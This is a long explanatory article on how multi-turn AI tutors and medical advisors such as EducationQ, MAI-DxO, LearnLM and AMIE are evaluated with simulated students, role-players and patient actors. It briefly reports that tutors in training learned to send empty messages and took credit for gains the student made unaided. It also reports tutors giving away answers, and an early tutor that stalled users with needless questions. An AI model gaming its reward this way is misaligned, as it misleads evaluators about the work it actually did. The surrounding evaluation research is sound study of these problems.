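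For the same reason, a good explanation can't help the student solve the problem sooner. SIT-Eval therefore can't reward B for a question that would help three turns later, and works more like a series of single-turn ratings within a live conversation. Unlike isolated prompts, it does test how each tutor continues from its own earlier replies. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations change direction abruptly and that the evaluation measures how well tutors follow rules, not how much students learn.

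### Releasing a patient's file on request

In medicine, evaluators can use cases that doctors have already diagnosed. Microsoft used such cases to test MAI-DxO, its AI diagnostic system, and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), existing medical AI typically examines all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

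*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an earlier version of the study, which used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system being tested sees two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the conversation.

A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only if the system asks for it specifically. At first, it answered "Not Available" when the file didn't contain a requested test result. The researchers noticed that this revealed which lines of enquiry were wrong, so the gatekeeper now invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

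A model judge scores how closely the final diagnosis matches the correct one, from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. When doctors graded 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 by human doctors, their agreement with the judge was good (κ of 0.70 and 0.87).

In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would refer most of the journal cases to specialists. The 2025 version used only generalists for comparison.

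The main benefit of MAI-DxO over an ordinary language model was lower testing costs, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown. In MAI-DxO, a single model plays five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading theory while another objects to expensive tests. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy by itself and 79.9% inside one version of MAI-DxO, a difference of about four cases. But the tests ordered cost an estimated $7,850 per case with o3 by itself and $2,396 with MAI-DxO.

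One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795. An evaluator who scored only the first message could easily have preferred o3 for its thorough set of tests.

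The gatekeeper made this easier than it would be on a ward. It answers in clinical language from a complete record, so it disclosed the patient's admission as soon as the system asked. A real patient might have been too ashamed to admit it or too confused to remember. The test measures whether a system asks the right questions, but not whether it can get a frightened person to answer them. All the patients in the journal cases are also ill, so those cases can't show whether a system finds diseases in healthy people. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those of doctors.

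### Clients without a known diagnosis

The three tests end in different ways, and only one of them has a correct ending.

| Test | What ends the conversation | What the final result measures |
|---|---|---|
| TeachLM | A model judge detects the end, or the turns run out | Six features of the conversation |
| SIT-Eval | The simulated student has solved the problem | Share of rule checks passed along the way |
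| MAI-DxO | The system commits itself to a diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis is correct, and the cost of reaching it |

Financial advice can be almost as easy to check as a diagnosis if the evaluator hides a fact that determines the correct advice. For example, a simulated client might have €5,000 in savings and ask which fund to buy. He also owes €4,000 on a credit card at 20% interest, or €800 a year, but his persona has him mention this only if the advisor asks about debts. The correct final plan pays off the card first. An advisor who immediately recommends three cheap funds may get a good single-turn rating but will fail this scenario.

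The criterion needs careful wording, though, because an advisor could add "pay off any expensive debts first" to every answer and pass without learning anything about Marek. Requiring the plan to specify what he should do with his €5,000, given the €4,000 debt, would prevent this.

The requirements that TurnFlow's simulated user adds to the Excel plan serve a similar purpose, because the judge can check whether the final reply calls the plan unfeasible. However, this method covers only problems that the evaluator has built to have one right answer. An undergraduate who asks METIS how to get started in research could reasonably follow many different plans, so Kumar and colleagues have to ask a judge how useful the last reply would be to that student. The final score then depends on the judge's opinion again.

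Counselling is even harder to evaluate this way. The evaluator can check a few definite duties, such as giving a client in crisis a helpline number. But a simulated client has no distress to relieve, so the obvious final score, whether the client feels better, can't be measured. If the simulated client writes that the conversation helped, this may reflect only the model's prediction of how such conversations end. The simulation also stops too early to measure later effects. For example, a client whose advisor challenges her account of a quarrel might be annoyed that evening but better off a month later.

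## Testing the simulated student before and after

A simulated student, unlike a simulated client, can take a test. The evaluator asks the student a question, lets a tutor talk to it, and then asks the same question or a similar one. The tutor's score is the student's improvement. If the questions have known answers, a program can mark the student's responses, and nobody has to judge whether the tutor's replies looked like good teaching.

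Over a set of N questions, the absolute learning gain y₁ − y₀ is the rise in the share of correct answers. A conversation can also talk a student out of a correct answer. If N₊ answers change from wrong to right and N₋ from right to wrong, then

gain = (N₊ − N₋) / N and harm ratio = N₋ / N₊.

On a 200-question test, a tutor that improves 20 of the student's answers and worsens none raises the score by ten percentage points, and so does a tutor that improves 60 and worsens 40. Their harm ratios (answers worsened divided by answers improved) are 0 and 0.67.

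### EducationQ

Shi and colleagues used both measures in EducationQ, which compares 14 tutor models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 198 come from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which non-experts score below 33%. The other 1,300 come from MMLU-Pro, with 100 in each of 13 subjects, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. The student is Llama 3.1 70B, which gets 47.73% right on its own.

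The tutor receives each question with the student's reasoning and answer, and is told whether the answer was correct. It can't see the answer options, so it can't just name the right letter. The student sees the options but doesn't learn whether its answer was correct. They have five exchanges, in which the tutor writes about 74 tokens (roughly 55 words) per turn and the student about 260. The student then answers the same question again and can see its earlier reasoning and the whole conversation.

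| Tutor | Gain (percentage points) | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.01 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.48 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.14 | 0.28 |
| o1-mini | 5.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.87 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.81 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.44 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.20 | 0.69 |

Llama 3.1 70B helped with 200 questions and harmed 36. Gemini helped with nearly as many, 188, but harmed 75, so it fell behind mainly because it turned more correct answers into wrong ones. The small Llama 3.1 8B ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable model, so a test of the tutors' own knowledge would have predicted the ranking poorly.

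Seven educators and one of the researchers read 50 pairs of conversations. In each pair, one conversation had led to an improvement and the other hadn't. On average, they rated the tutors 7.38 out of 10 in the successful conversations and 6.41 in the others. None of them noticed a tutor revealing an answer.

All 14 models date from 2024, so the ranking can't be used to judge current tutors. The method is still in use, and its weaknesses don't depend on the models' age.

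### Twenty-five questions against sixteen

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. Llama's gain of 12.63 points there is equivalent to 25 questions, and the 8.08-point gain of another tutor, Qwen 2.5 72B, is equivalent to 16.

Llama 3.1 70B was both the best tutor and the student, so it may have done well because it was talking to a copy of itself. Shi and colleagues checked this by having three models tutor each other and themselves. In questions gained, the results were:

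| Student | Tutor: Llama 3.1 70B | Tutor: Qwen 2.5 72B | Tutor: Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 14 | 5 | 0 |

The tutors rank in the same order in every row. Llama leads Qwen by nine questions when Llama is the student, eight when Qwen is, and nine when Mistral Nemo is, so there is no sign that models do better when tutoring copies of themselves. But the size of the gain depends heavily on which model plays the student.

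A lead of nine questions isn't firm evidence either. With Llama as the student, 22 questions improved only under Llama's tutoring and eight only under Qwen's, so the two tutors led to different results on at least 30 questions. If the tutors were equally good, a lead this large would still arise by chance at least 15% of the time. Llama's lead over Gemini is 53 answers on all 1,498 questions, which would rarely happen by chance.

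The measured gain also depends on the choice of questions. In a separate run on all 448 questions of the main GPQA set, which includes the 198, Llama gained only 6.92 points, or 31 questions. When the researchers repeated that run, no tutor's gain changed by more than one question, but they had set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the variation between runs.

### When the tutor gives the answer away

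EducationQ hides the answer options from the tutor. *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the tutor say anything and measures how often it gives away the answer. Its Success@k measure is the share of conversations in which the student reaches the correct answer at least once within the first k turns. Its Telling@k measure is the share in which the tutor states the answer within the first k turns, before the student has reached it.

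Suppose a simulated student, Hanna, is stuck on 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6, where the answer is x = 9. Assistant A, assistant B and a program that only writes "Try again" each have 20 conversations with her.

| Conversations out of 20 | A | B | "Try again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna reaches 9 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| The tutor states 9 first | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Hanna reaches 9 without being told | 3 | 11 | 6 |

Judged by success rate alone, A is better, at 90% to B's 60%. But in 15 of A's 18 successes, Hanna only repeated what A had told her. B has 11 successes without telling her the answer, though the program's result suggests that Hanna would have managed about six of those anyway.

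The third row requires the evaluator to count success and telling together in each conversation. The MathDial team reports them separately, for tutors that taught a language model to solve school word problems:

| Tutor | Success@5 | Telling@5 | Success@10 | Telling@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 29% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
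| Small model trained on human tutoring | 30% | <1% | 39% | 4% |
| Human teachers | 59% | <1% | 82% | 4% |

ChatGPT's large lead over the small model after ten turns may come partly from telling the student the answer. If the student succeeded in every conversation where ChatGPT did this, only 21% of the conversations were successes without telling, fewer than the tutor with a single stock question achieved. The true figure could be anywhere from 21% to 53%. For the human teachers it is at least 78%, so their advantage holds however much the two measures overlap.

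Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues replaced the single success with a solve rate, the share of many sampled attempts that are correct. They reported how much tutoring raised it, along with a leak rate, the share of conversations in which a model judge finds that the tutor gave the solution away. DeepSeek V3 raised the solve rate more than LearnLM did but also leaked more often, and other pairs of models show the same pattern. GPT-4o raised the solve rate by 33.1 points and leaked in 35.2% of conversations, while Qwen2.5-72B raised it by 38.7 points and leaked in 61.0%.

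Leak rates from different studies aren't comparable. The same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, leaked in 29% of conversations in this study and in 93% in the 2026 study by Macina and colleagues. Both studies drew their problems from the same collection, but Gemma 3 judged the leaks in this study and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them in the newer one. The newer study may also have defined leaks more strictly, since the judge it used in training counts a leak if the tutor names the key method before the student has attempted anything.

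### Newer tutors and a narrower range

That 2026 study produced EDUARDO, the tutor trained by testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's messages hidden. Macina and colleagues ran EDUARDO and several other tutors through the same test on 494 problems. Gains are normalised, so each is a share of the possible improvement.

| Tutor | Gives the solution away | Gain on a new problem | Gain on the tutored problem |
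|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO-27B | 9% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor | 83% | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Only EDUARDO and the tutor by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had trained with this student model. The competent tutors produce similar gains, and a tutor that nearly always gives the solution away still produces two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on a new problem. The researchers call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors and base their claims about quality on other tests.

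One of those tests rates a single reply in the middle of a fixed conversation. When Macina and colleagues trained several versions of a small EDUARDO, this rating separated them more clearly than the gain, which is a final score from a whole conversation. The full version gained 0.25, and an automatic scorer rated its replies above the human teacher's in 78% of cases. The version trained without a penalty for telling gained 0.23 and was rated higher than the teacher in 65%. The version trained with the tutored problem as its test also gained 0.23 on new problems, and was rated higher in 56%. The evidence is limited because each version was trained only once and the scorer rates teaching style, not learning.

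*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) tries to make the simulated student more demanding. The student has a written record of the skills it has mastered, the skills it lacks and its false beliefs. After each tutor message, a language model updates the record, and the student then answers according to it. The model must leave the record unchanged if the tutor only praises the student, asks it to try again or gives the final answer.

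The tutor, AdaTutor, chooses between six kinds of help. After up to five messages, its students had solved 72.7% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, up from 4.3% at the start. A tutor that always gave worked examples reached 66.4%, and one that always gave short hints reached only 8.4%. These results come largely from the rules for updating the record. Under those rules, "a correct general method plus a worked example can establish mastery", and a student who lacks a skill acquires it only if the tutor supplies the method or helps derive it. The hints can have at most 20 words and may not name an operation, so they rarely do either. A real pupil might well learn more from a hint than these rules allow.

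Tutors can also achieve these scores with less adaptation to the student than the design suggests. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, a version of AdaTutor that had no access to the conversation reached 66.7%, compared with 63.9% for the version that had the full conversation.

### Would trying again have worked as well?

None of these simulated students learns as a person does. A language model's knowledge is fixed once its training ends, and a conversation only adds text to its input. If the evaluator deletes the conversation, the student loses any gain. A simulated gain therefore measures how much the text of the conversation helps the model during the test.

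Tutoring text can help a simulated student by giving it information it didn't have. *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of programming tutors designed so that the student lacked such information. The 100 tasks come from software projects that began after the student model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The tutor has information about how the project's files depend on each other and how to solve the task, and the student has part of this or none. After the conversation, the student writes the program while seeing only the last 60 words of each tutor message, as a rough stand-in for limited memory.

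Before tutoring, the student's pass score was 21.2%. It rose to 38.7% with GPT-4o as the tutor and to 43.7% with the researchers' improved version of GPT-4o. When the researchers skipped the conversation and gave the student all the information directly, it rose to 51.9%. This measure therefore ranks giving the student the information above tutoring. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to get a program written, but the measure can't show that a tutor develops a skill.

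Wang and colleagues report relative gains, (y₁ − y₀) / y₀, which make weak students look especially teachable. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain, while a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. With GPT-4o, the relative gain was 207.8% for beginners and 23.5% for advanced students.

The conversation can also help a student use knowledge it already has, by making it think longer or by telling it that its first answer was wrong. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of having a capable model play someone who lacks its knowledge. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) introduces the term "competence leakage" for when the model reveals that knowledge.

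*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested how often models playing students who had given a particular wrong answer would switch to the correct one. Llama 3.1 8B switched in 73% of arithmetic problems when the teacher addressed the misconception behind the answer, and in 59% when the teacher said only that the answer was wrong. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 91% and 73%. These models could often solve the problems they were pretending to get wrong. In EducationQ and the EDUARDO study, the student model makes its own mistakes, so it should have less hidden knowledge to fall back on.

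Still, EducationQ's tutors have the results of the student's first attempt, and their questions could easily reveal which answers were wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the student got 105 questions wrong at first. If it learned only that these answers were wrong and guessed among the three remaining options, it would correct about 35. Under Llama's tutoring, it corrected 34. On the MMLU-Pro questions, most of which have ten options, the same guessing would correct about 75, but the student corrected around 166 under Llama's tutoring. Guessing could therefore account for all of the corrections on GPQA Diamond and less than half of those on MMLU-Pro. The design doesn't rule out guessing, though nobody has shown that the student did guess.

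The obvious check is to let the simulated student try again without a tutor. None of the six studies includes this condition in its main results, though each has something similar.

| Study | Nearest thing to no tutoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EducationQ | Mistral Nemo tutors itself | No net gain |
| MathDial | "What is the next step?" | 25% success |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | LearnLM 1.5 Pro, which rarely tells | Solve rate up 1.5 points |
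| Wang and colleagues | Weak tutor (Qwen2-7B) with advanced students | Pass score down 0.3% |
| EDUARDO | Untrained tutor whose messages were 70% empty | Gain of 0.10 |
| AdaTutor | Tutor only asks the student to explain its reasoning | From 4.3% to 7.3% on GSM8K; from 14.4% to 40.6% on ScienceQA |

The results differ on how much the simulated student improves without useful tutoring. In the programming study and the one by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a conversation with an unhelpful tutor hardly improved the student, so trying again probably explains little of the larger gains in those studies. The EDUARDO result is more worrying, because a technical fault left most of one tutor's messages blank, yet the student still made a tenth of the possible improvement, about half of what it made with Gemini 3.1 Pro. During development, Macina and colleagues also saw tutors learn to send messages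 without content and get credit for gains that the student made unaided.

AdaTutor's result on ScienceQA has a simpler explanation. Its score counts a question as solved if the student is right at any point, so extra attempts can raise the score but never lower it. On a question with four options, a student who never repeats a wrong choice will be right by the fourth attempt. Success@k has the same weakness, but a single test at the end can also show that the student got worse.

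Evaluators can rank tutors without a control for the effect of trying again if that effect is the same under every tutor. It then cancels out when they subtract one tutor's gain from another's, and Llama's 3.5-point lead over Gemini in EducationQ is unaffected. It doesn't cancel out if one tutor gets the student to write more, or reveals more clearly that the first answer was wrong. Any claim about how much a tutor taught needs the control, whether the students are people or models. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), real learners' scores on a question that the session hadn't covered rose from 15% to 64%, by similar amounts in all conditions. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, found that few studies measure human learning, and even fewer measure whether it lasts.

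EducationQ could include the control as a fifteenth tutor, a program that answers every message with "Please think it through again". A second version could add only a statement of whether the first answer was right, since every tutor has that information. Both would be cheaper to run than any of the 14 models. If the student gained four points with the first version, seven points of its gain with Llama would still be due to Llama's teaching, but its 3.81-point gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be no better than its gain with the control.

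## People who play the student or patient

Google has tested AI tutors and an AI doctor with people, instead of language models, playing the student or patient. It also asked a second group of experts to judge the conversations. The tutoring studies show how much a final score can depend on which group gives it.

### From free conversation to a bank of scenarios

Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, tried two kinds of conversation. In the first, learners picked an academic YouTube video and discussed it with an AI tutor for 45 minutes, without a scenario. In the second, graduate-level experts followed a scenario, playing learners in their own subject, and talked to two tutors about the same video. The two tutors were Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt and an early LearnLM, a version of Gemini with extra training for teaching.

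Learners without a scenario may want to learn something, but they are more likely to have short or lazy conversations. Experts can discuss difficult topics and notice errors, but they may not ask naive questions and are "not actually learning". Real learners would make the test more valid, but they are hard to recruit, and giving them a tutor that may be poor is hard to justify.

In the free conversations, with 33 ratings for one tutor and 27 for the other, learners' answers differed significantly on only one of seven questions, which asked how confident they felt about applying what they had learned. Teaching experts who compared 189 pairs of scenario-based conversations significantly preferred LearnLM on four of five questions.

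For *LearnLM* (2024), published that December, the LearnLM Team used only scenarios, because free conversations tend to wander and are hard to compare. It asked schools, education companies and Google's product teams how they wanted to use AI. Team members, including two with years of experience in teaching and training teachers, then wrote 49 scenarios from a template. One of them looks like this:

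| Field | What the writer decides | Python scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and topic | One of eight subjects, then a topic | Computer science: introduction to Python |
| Setting | Classroom or self-taught | Classroom |
| Learning goal | New topic, homework, test preparation or practice | Homework |
| Material | A video, image or file, or nothing | The student's program for counting vowels, consonants, capitals and small letters |
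| Persona | Three to six habits and motives | Gives minimal answers, shows no working, asks no questions, wants the solution |
| Opening message | The exact words, sent automatically | "Why doesn't this work?" and the code |
| Conversation plan | Background, and what to do during the conversation | Look for a quick fix; see if the tutor helps you notice that the program counts punctuation marks as letters |
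| Instructions to the tutor | What a school or company would tell it | Be brief and encouraging; guide the student without giving away the code |

The persona describes how the learner generally behaves, and the conversation plan describes what should happen in a particular conversation. In one plan, a learner with little confidence and limited English practises algebra, and the role-player checks whether the tutor offers encouragement and simplifies its language. Another plan tells a medical student to ask for a quiz on two kinds of newborn jaundice and get the first answer wrong on purpose. This gives every tutor a mistake to correct, but the role-player still chooses when to make it and how to word it.

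Before playing a scenario, the role-players took a short training course and passed a quiz. Each then played the same learner with two unnamed tutors in random order, for at least five messages on each side. The team collected 2,360 conversations. Reviewers later judged that the role-player had followed the persona in 93.2% of the transcripts. The team's paper reports the number of role-players as both 168 and 186, and the number of reviewers as both 228 and 248.

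### Why the role-players didn't have the last word

Using separate reviewers spares the role-players from doing two jobs at once and lets several people judge the same conversation, whereas only one person can have played the student. The team aimed for three reviewers per pair of conversations, which averages out some of their differences in taste. Jurenka and colleagues add that learners can't always judge teaching quality or accuracy. The role-players in the 2024 study were experienced tutors who could judge both, but they had just spent two conversations playing a student without that expertise.

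The reviewers preferred LearnLM to the other three models. On a scale where 0% means no preference, their average preference was 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The role-players also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and the other two.

The team found a similar split in a smaller study of medical education, in which 18 medical students played the learner and nine physicians who teach reviewed the transcripts. The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the students had no decisive preference. This difference may reflect the number of comparisons each group made rather than a real disagreement. The students' average preference was 9.9% on how enjoyable the tutor was, larger than the physicians' 6.1% on teaching quality. But the 290 conversations form 145 pairs, so the students made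 only about 145 comparisons on each question. Conversations received a median of three physician reviews, so the physicians made roughly three times as many comparisons, and a preference of the same size was easier to detect.

### The 2025 arena

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* repeated the design in May 2025 with newer models, again using 49 scenarios. In the first stage, 189 educators played learners in 1,333 match-ups, or 2,666 conversations. In the second, 206 educators and other experts reviewed the match-ups and made 4,306 assessments, about 3.2 per match-up.

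The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o. One version dated from August 2024, and the other, which the team calls ChatGPT-4o, was in the ChatGPT app at the time. Excluding ties, reviewers chose Gemini as the better tutor over ChatGPT-4o in 61.0% of cases, over Claude in 71.3%, over o3 in 74.2% and over the older GPT-4o in 81.8%.

The team converted these preferences into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tutor i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

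P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

This assumption probably matters a lot for the order of Gemini's rivals. An average of 6.8 educators played each of the 49 scenarios for each pair of models, so the 1,333 match-ups (49 × 6.8 × 4) apparently covered only four pairs, each with Gemini on one side. All ten possible pairs would have needed about 3,330. ChatGPT-4o's odds against Gemini were 0.390/0.610, or 0.64, and the older GPT-4o's were 0.182/0.818, or 0.22. The formula implies that ChatGPT-4o would beat the older version in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.22), or 74%, of match-ups, although apparently nobody compared the two directly.

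The role-players also chose the conversation in which they had been better able to achieve their learning goal, and the reviewers chose the tutor that had better helped the student achieve it. The role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o joint first, but the reviewers of the same conversations ranked Gemini first on its own.

Too little data is a less likely explanation here than in the medical study. These two models had about 333 match-ups. If 60% of the role-players had truly preferred Gemini, that many would very probably have been enough to detect it, even if a quarter had been ties.

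The team's explanation is that students often like immediate help that isn't good teaching. This is plausible, especially since some personas, like the Python student, want only the solution. A role-player who plays such a persona faithfully should be pleased with a tutor that simply gives the solution.

But the reviewers filled in a 25-item rubric on teaching quality before they stated a preference. The 2024 version of the rubric included items on whether the tutor gave away answers too quickly, encouraged the student to think and guided the student to discover mistakes. Someone who has just marked a tutor down on several such items is unlikely to say it served the learning goal better. The team could separate the two explanations by having half the reviewers state their preference before they see the rubric.

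Google was also assessing its own model, with scenarios and a rubric that its team had developed. It had added LearnLM's training for teaching to Gemini shortly before the test. The educators didn't know which model they were using, so they couldn't deliberately favour Google. However, hiding the names doesn't help if the rubric gives higher scores for behaviour that Google trained its model to show. Google also has a commercial interest in the result, which Google Cloud has used to promote Gemini 2.5 as "the leading model for learning".

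### Whose judgement should count

The two groups answered similarly worded questions, but the role-players could judge whether a student with this persona would feel helped, while the reviewers could judge whether the tutor followed accepted principles of good teaching. A school that wants to know whether a chatbot will do pupils' homework for them should give more weight to the reviewers' answers.

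The role-players' view still matters, because a tutor can't teach students who stop using it. Jurenka and colleagues learned from feedback that earlier versions of LearnLM slowed users down and frustrated them with unnecessary questions. They then trained the model to hold back answers less. A reviewer may see patience in a series of questions that the person in the conversation finds obstructive. In the 2024 study, role-players were about as willing to keep using LearnLM as they were Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

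Participants sometimes see larger differences than reviewers do. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), counsellors wrote principles to improve AI patients used for training. They saw a larger improvement in their own AI patients than five outside counsellors did. The outside counsellors agreed only weakly on which patient was better, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.05 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The creators may have overrated their own work, but the outside counsellors' disagreement would also have hidden part of any real improvement.

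Expert opinion is also an uncertain guide to how much students learn. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) had expert tutors compare lesson plans and practice problems written by AI tutors, and separately measured real students' test gains. The experts clearly preferred some models over others, but some low-ranked models still matched human tutors on learning gain. The LearnLM Team later studied real pupils in UK classrooms in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

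### A doctor tested with patient actors

Medicine already used trained actors, written cases and scoring checklists before AI advisors existed. Google uses all three to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that conducts medical consultations. Its early versions worked by text chat. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated text consultations, conversational systems of this kind matched or beat primary care physicians on diagnosis, treatment recommendations and perceived empathy.

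Nagda and colleagues warn that the text studies may have underestimated the physicians, who are more used to telephone and video. Their pilot study supports this. On 20 cases scored by a model judge, physicians got 55.6% of the available points by text, 66.7% by voice and 68.9% by video. AMIE got 72.4%, 73.7% and 79.7%, so its lead was 17 points by text, 7 by voice and 11 by video. Averages over 20 cases are imprecise, but the physicians' improvement suggests that part of AMIE's earlier advantage came from making them type.

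The main study, from August 2026, compared consultations with AMIE by video, AMIE by text and physicians by video. Fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 cases, and each case was run all three ways. Ten physicians conducted the human consultations. Another 20 physicians, with an average of 15 years' experience after specialist training, evaluated the recordings. The same evaluator judged all three consultations for a case, in random order and without being told who had conducted them.

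In one case, the actor plays Maria Lopez, who is 38 and has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week. She mentions some details only if asked, including that she has taken ibuprofen almost daily for her knee. She worries about cancer and holds her stomach when she describes the pain. The correct diagnosis is gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining. The evaluator has a 20-point checklist for the case, with six points for the medical history, four each for observation and examination, for reasoning, and for treatment, and two for communication. For example, asking about painkillers earns one point, and so does stopping or reducing the ibuprofen.

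After each consultation, AMIE or the physician listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and described a treatment plan. The evaluators scored these answers along with the conversation, and the actors rated their own experience. AMIE could write several drafts of its answers and combine them, so the diagnosis score partly measures what it could work out after the conversation.

| Measure | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
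|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 90% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Case checklist, all points | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Medical history | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Reasoning | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |

AMIE by video ranked the correct diagnosis first significantly more often than the physicians did (p = 0.039), but the difference in how often the correct diagnosis was among the first three wasn't significant (p = 0.179). AMIE scored significantly higher in all five areas of the checklist. Consultations took about nine minutes in both video arms, so longer consultations don't explain AMIE's higher scores.

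Observation and examination contributed more to AMIE's lead than any other area. If every case distributes its 20 points as Maria's does, an assumption that reproduces the three overall scores in the table, this area accounts for 5.4 points of AMIE's 14.7-point lead over the physicians. The physicians often asked questions instead of guiding the patient through an examination, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. The cases were designed to include things to see and examine, so this habit may have lowered the physicians' scores more than it would have in an ordinary mix of video calls.

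The same area explains most of the difference between AMIE's two versions. Video raised AMIE's checklist score by eight points but its rate of correct diagnoses by only one. An evaluator who scored only the diagnosis would have concluded that seeing the patient made almost no difference. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses may have become too easy for AMIE to show an improvement. They also point out that medical history alone is enough to diagnose most outpatient cases correctly.

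### What the actors noticed

Unlike the tutoring role-players, the actors didn't reverse or erase the main result. They rated AMIE by video significantly higher than the physicians for assessing their condition (91% against 81%) and explaining it (88% against 79%). Both the actors and the evaluators rated AMIE higher on empathy, but the difference was significant for the evaluators (82% against 71%, p = 0.003) and not for the actors (76% against 69%, p = 0.472).

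The evaluators rated AMIE higher than the physicians at fostering a relationship with the patient (80% against 69%), but the actors favoured the physicians for building a partnership (74% against 66%). The actors rated the two almost equally on rapport, with 82% for the physicians and 81% for AMIE. Neither difference in the actors' ratings was significant. The paper's abstract states that actors preferred the physicians on both points, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

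In interviews, actors described AMIE as thorough and unhurried but found its conversation unnatural. Its silences left some unsure whether they were still connected. A reviewer may barely notice a silence that leaves a worried patient deciding whether to repeat the question or hang up.

The physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face. This made the two arms more alike, but it took away eye contact and facial expressions, which help a physician gain a patient's trust. AMIE's voice still sounded synthetic, so actors and evaluators could tell which was the AI, and their opinions of AI could have influenced them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, so here too the developer was testing its own system.

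During development, the researchers also tested AMIE without actors. The system has one component that talks, one that detects visible and audible signs of illness, and one that plans the consultation. In 500 single-turn tests, the talking component scored 42% by itself, 58% with the observing component, and 59% with the planner added as well. In 20 simulated consultations, the full system scored 87% and the talking component alone 71%, and the researchers attribute marked improvements in thoroughness to the planner. A developer who ran only the single-turn tests might have removed the planner. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated consultations described visible symptoms in words, which left less for the observing component to do.

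### A known diagnosis and a pretended mistake

An actor can play Maria without having gastritis, because the case file contains the diagnosis and the test is whether the advisor can find it. The actor's own medical knowledge hardly matters as long as she gives the right information when asked. Tutoring is different because the student has to learn something, and a role-player who already knows the algebra can't show whether the tutor taught it.

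The medical studies have the same problem when success depends on what the patient does. AMIE can earn a point for explaining clearly that ibuprofen may be causing the pain, but the actor can't show whether a real patient like Maria would understand this and stop taking it. Trained actors also describe their symptoms from notes, which people who consult a medical chatbot don't have. The actors can't convincingly show a rash, so the study left out skin conditions, and few were old enough to play elderly patients, who often have several illnesses at once.

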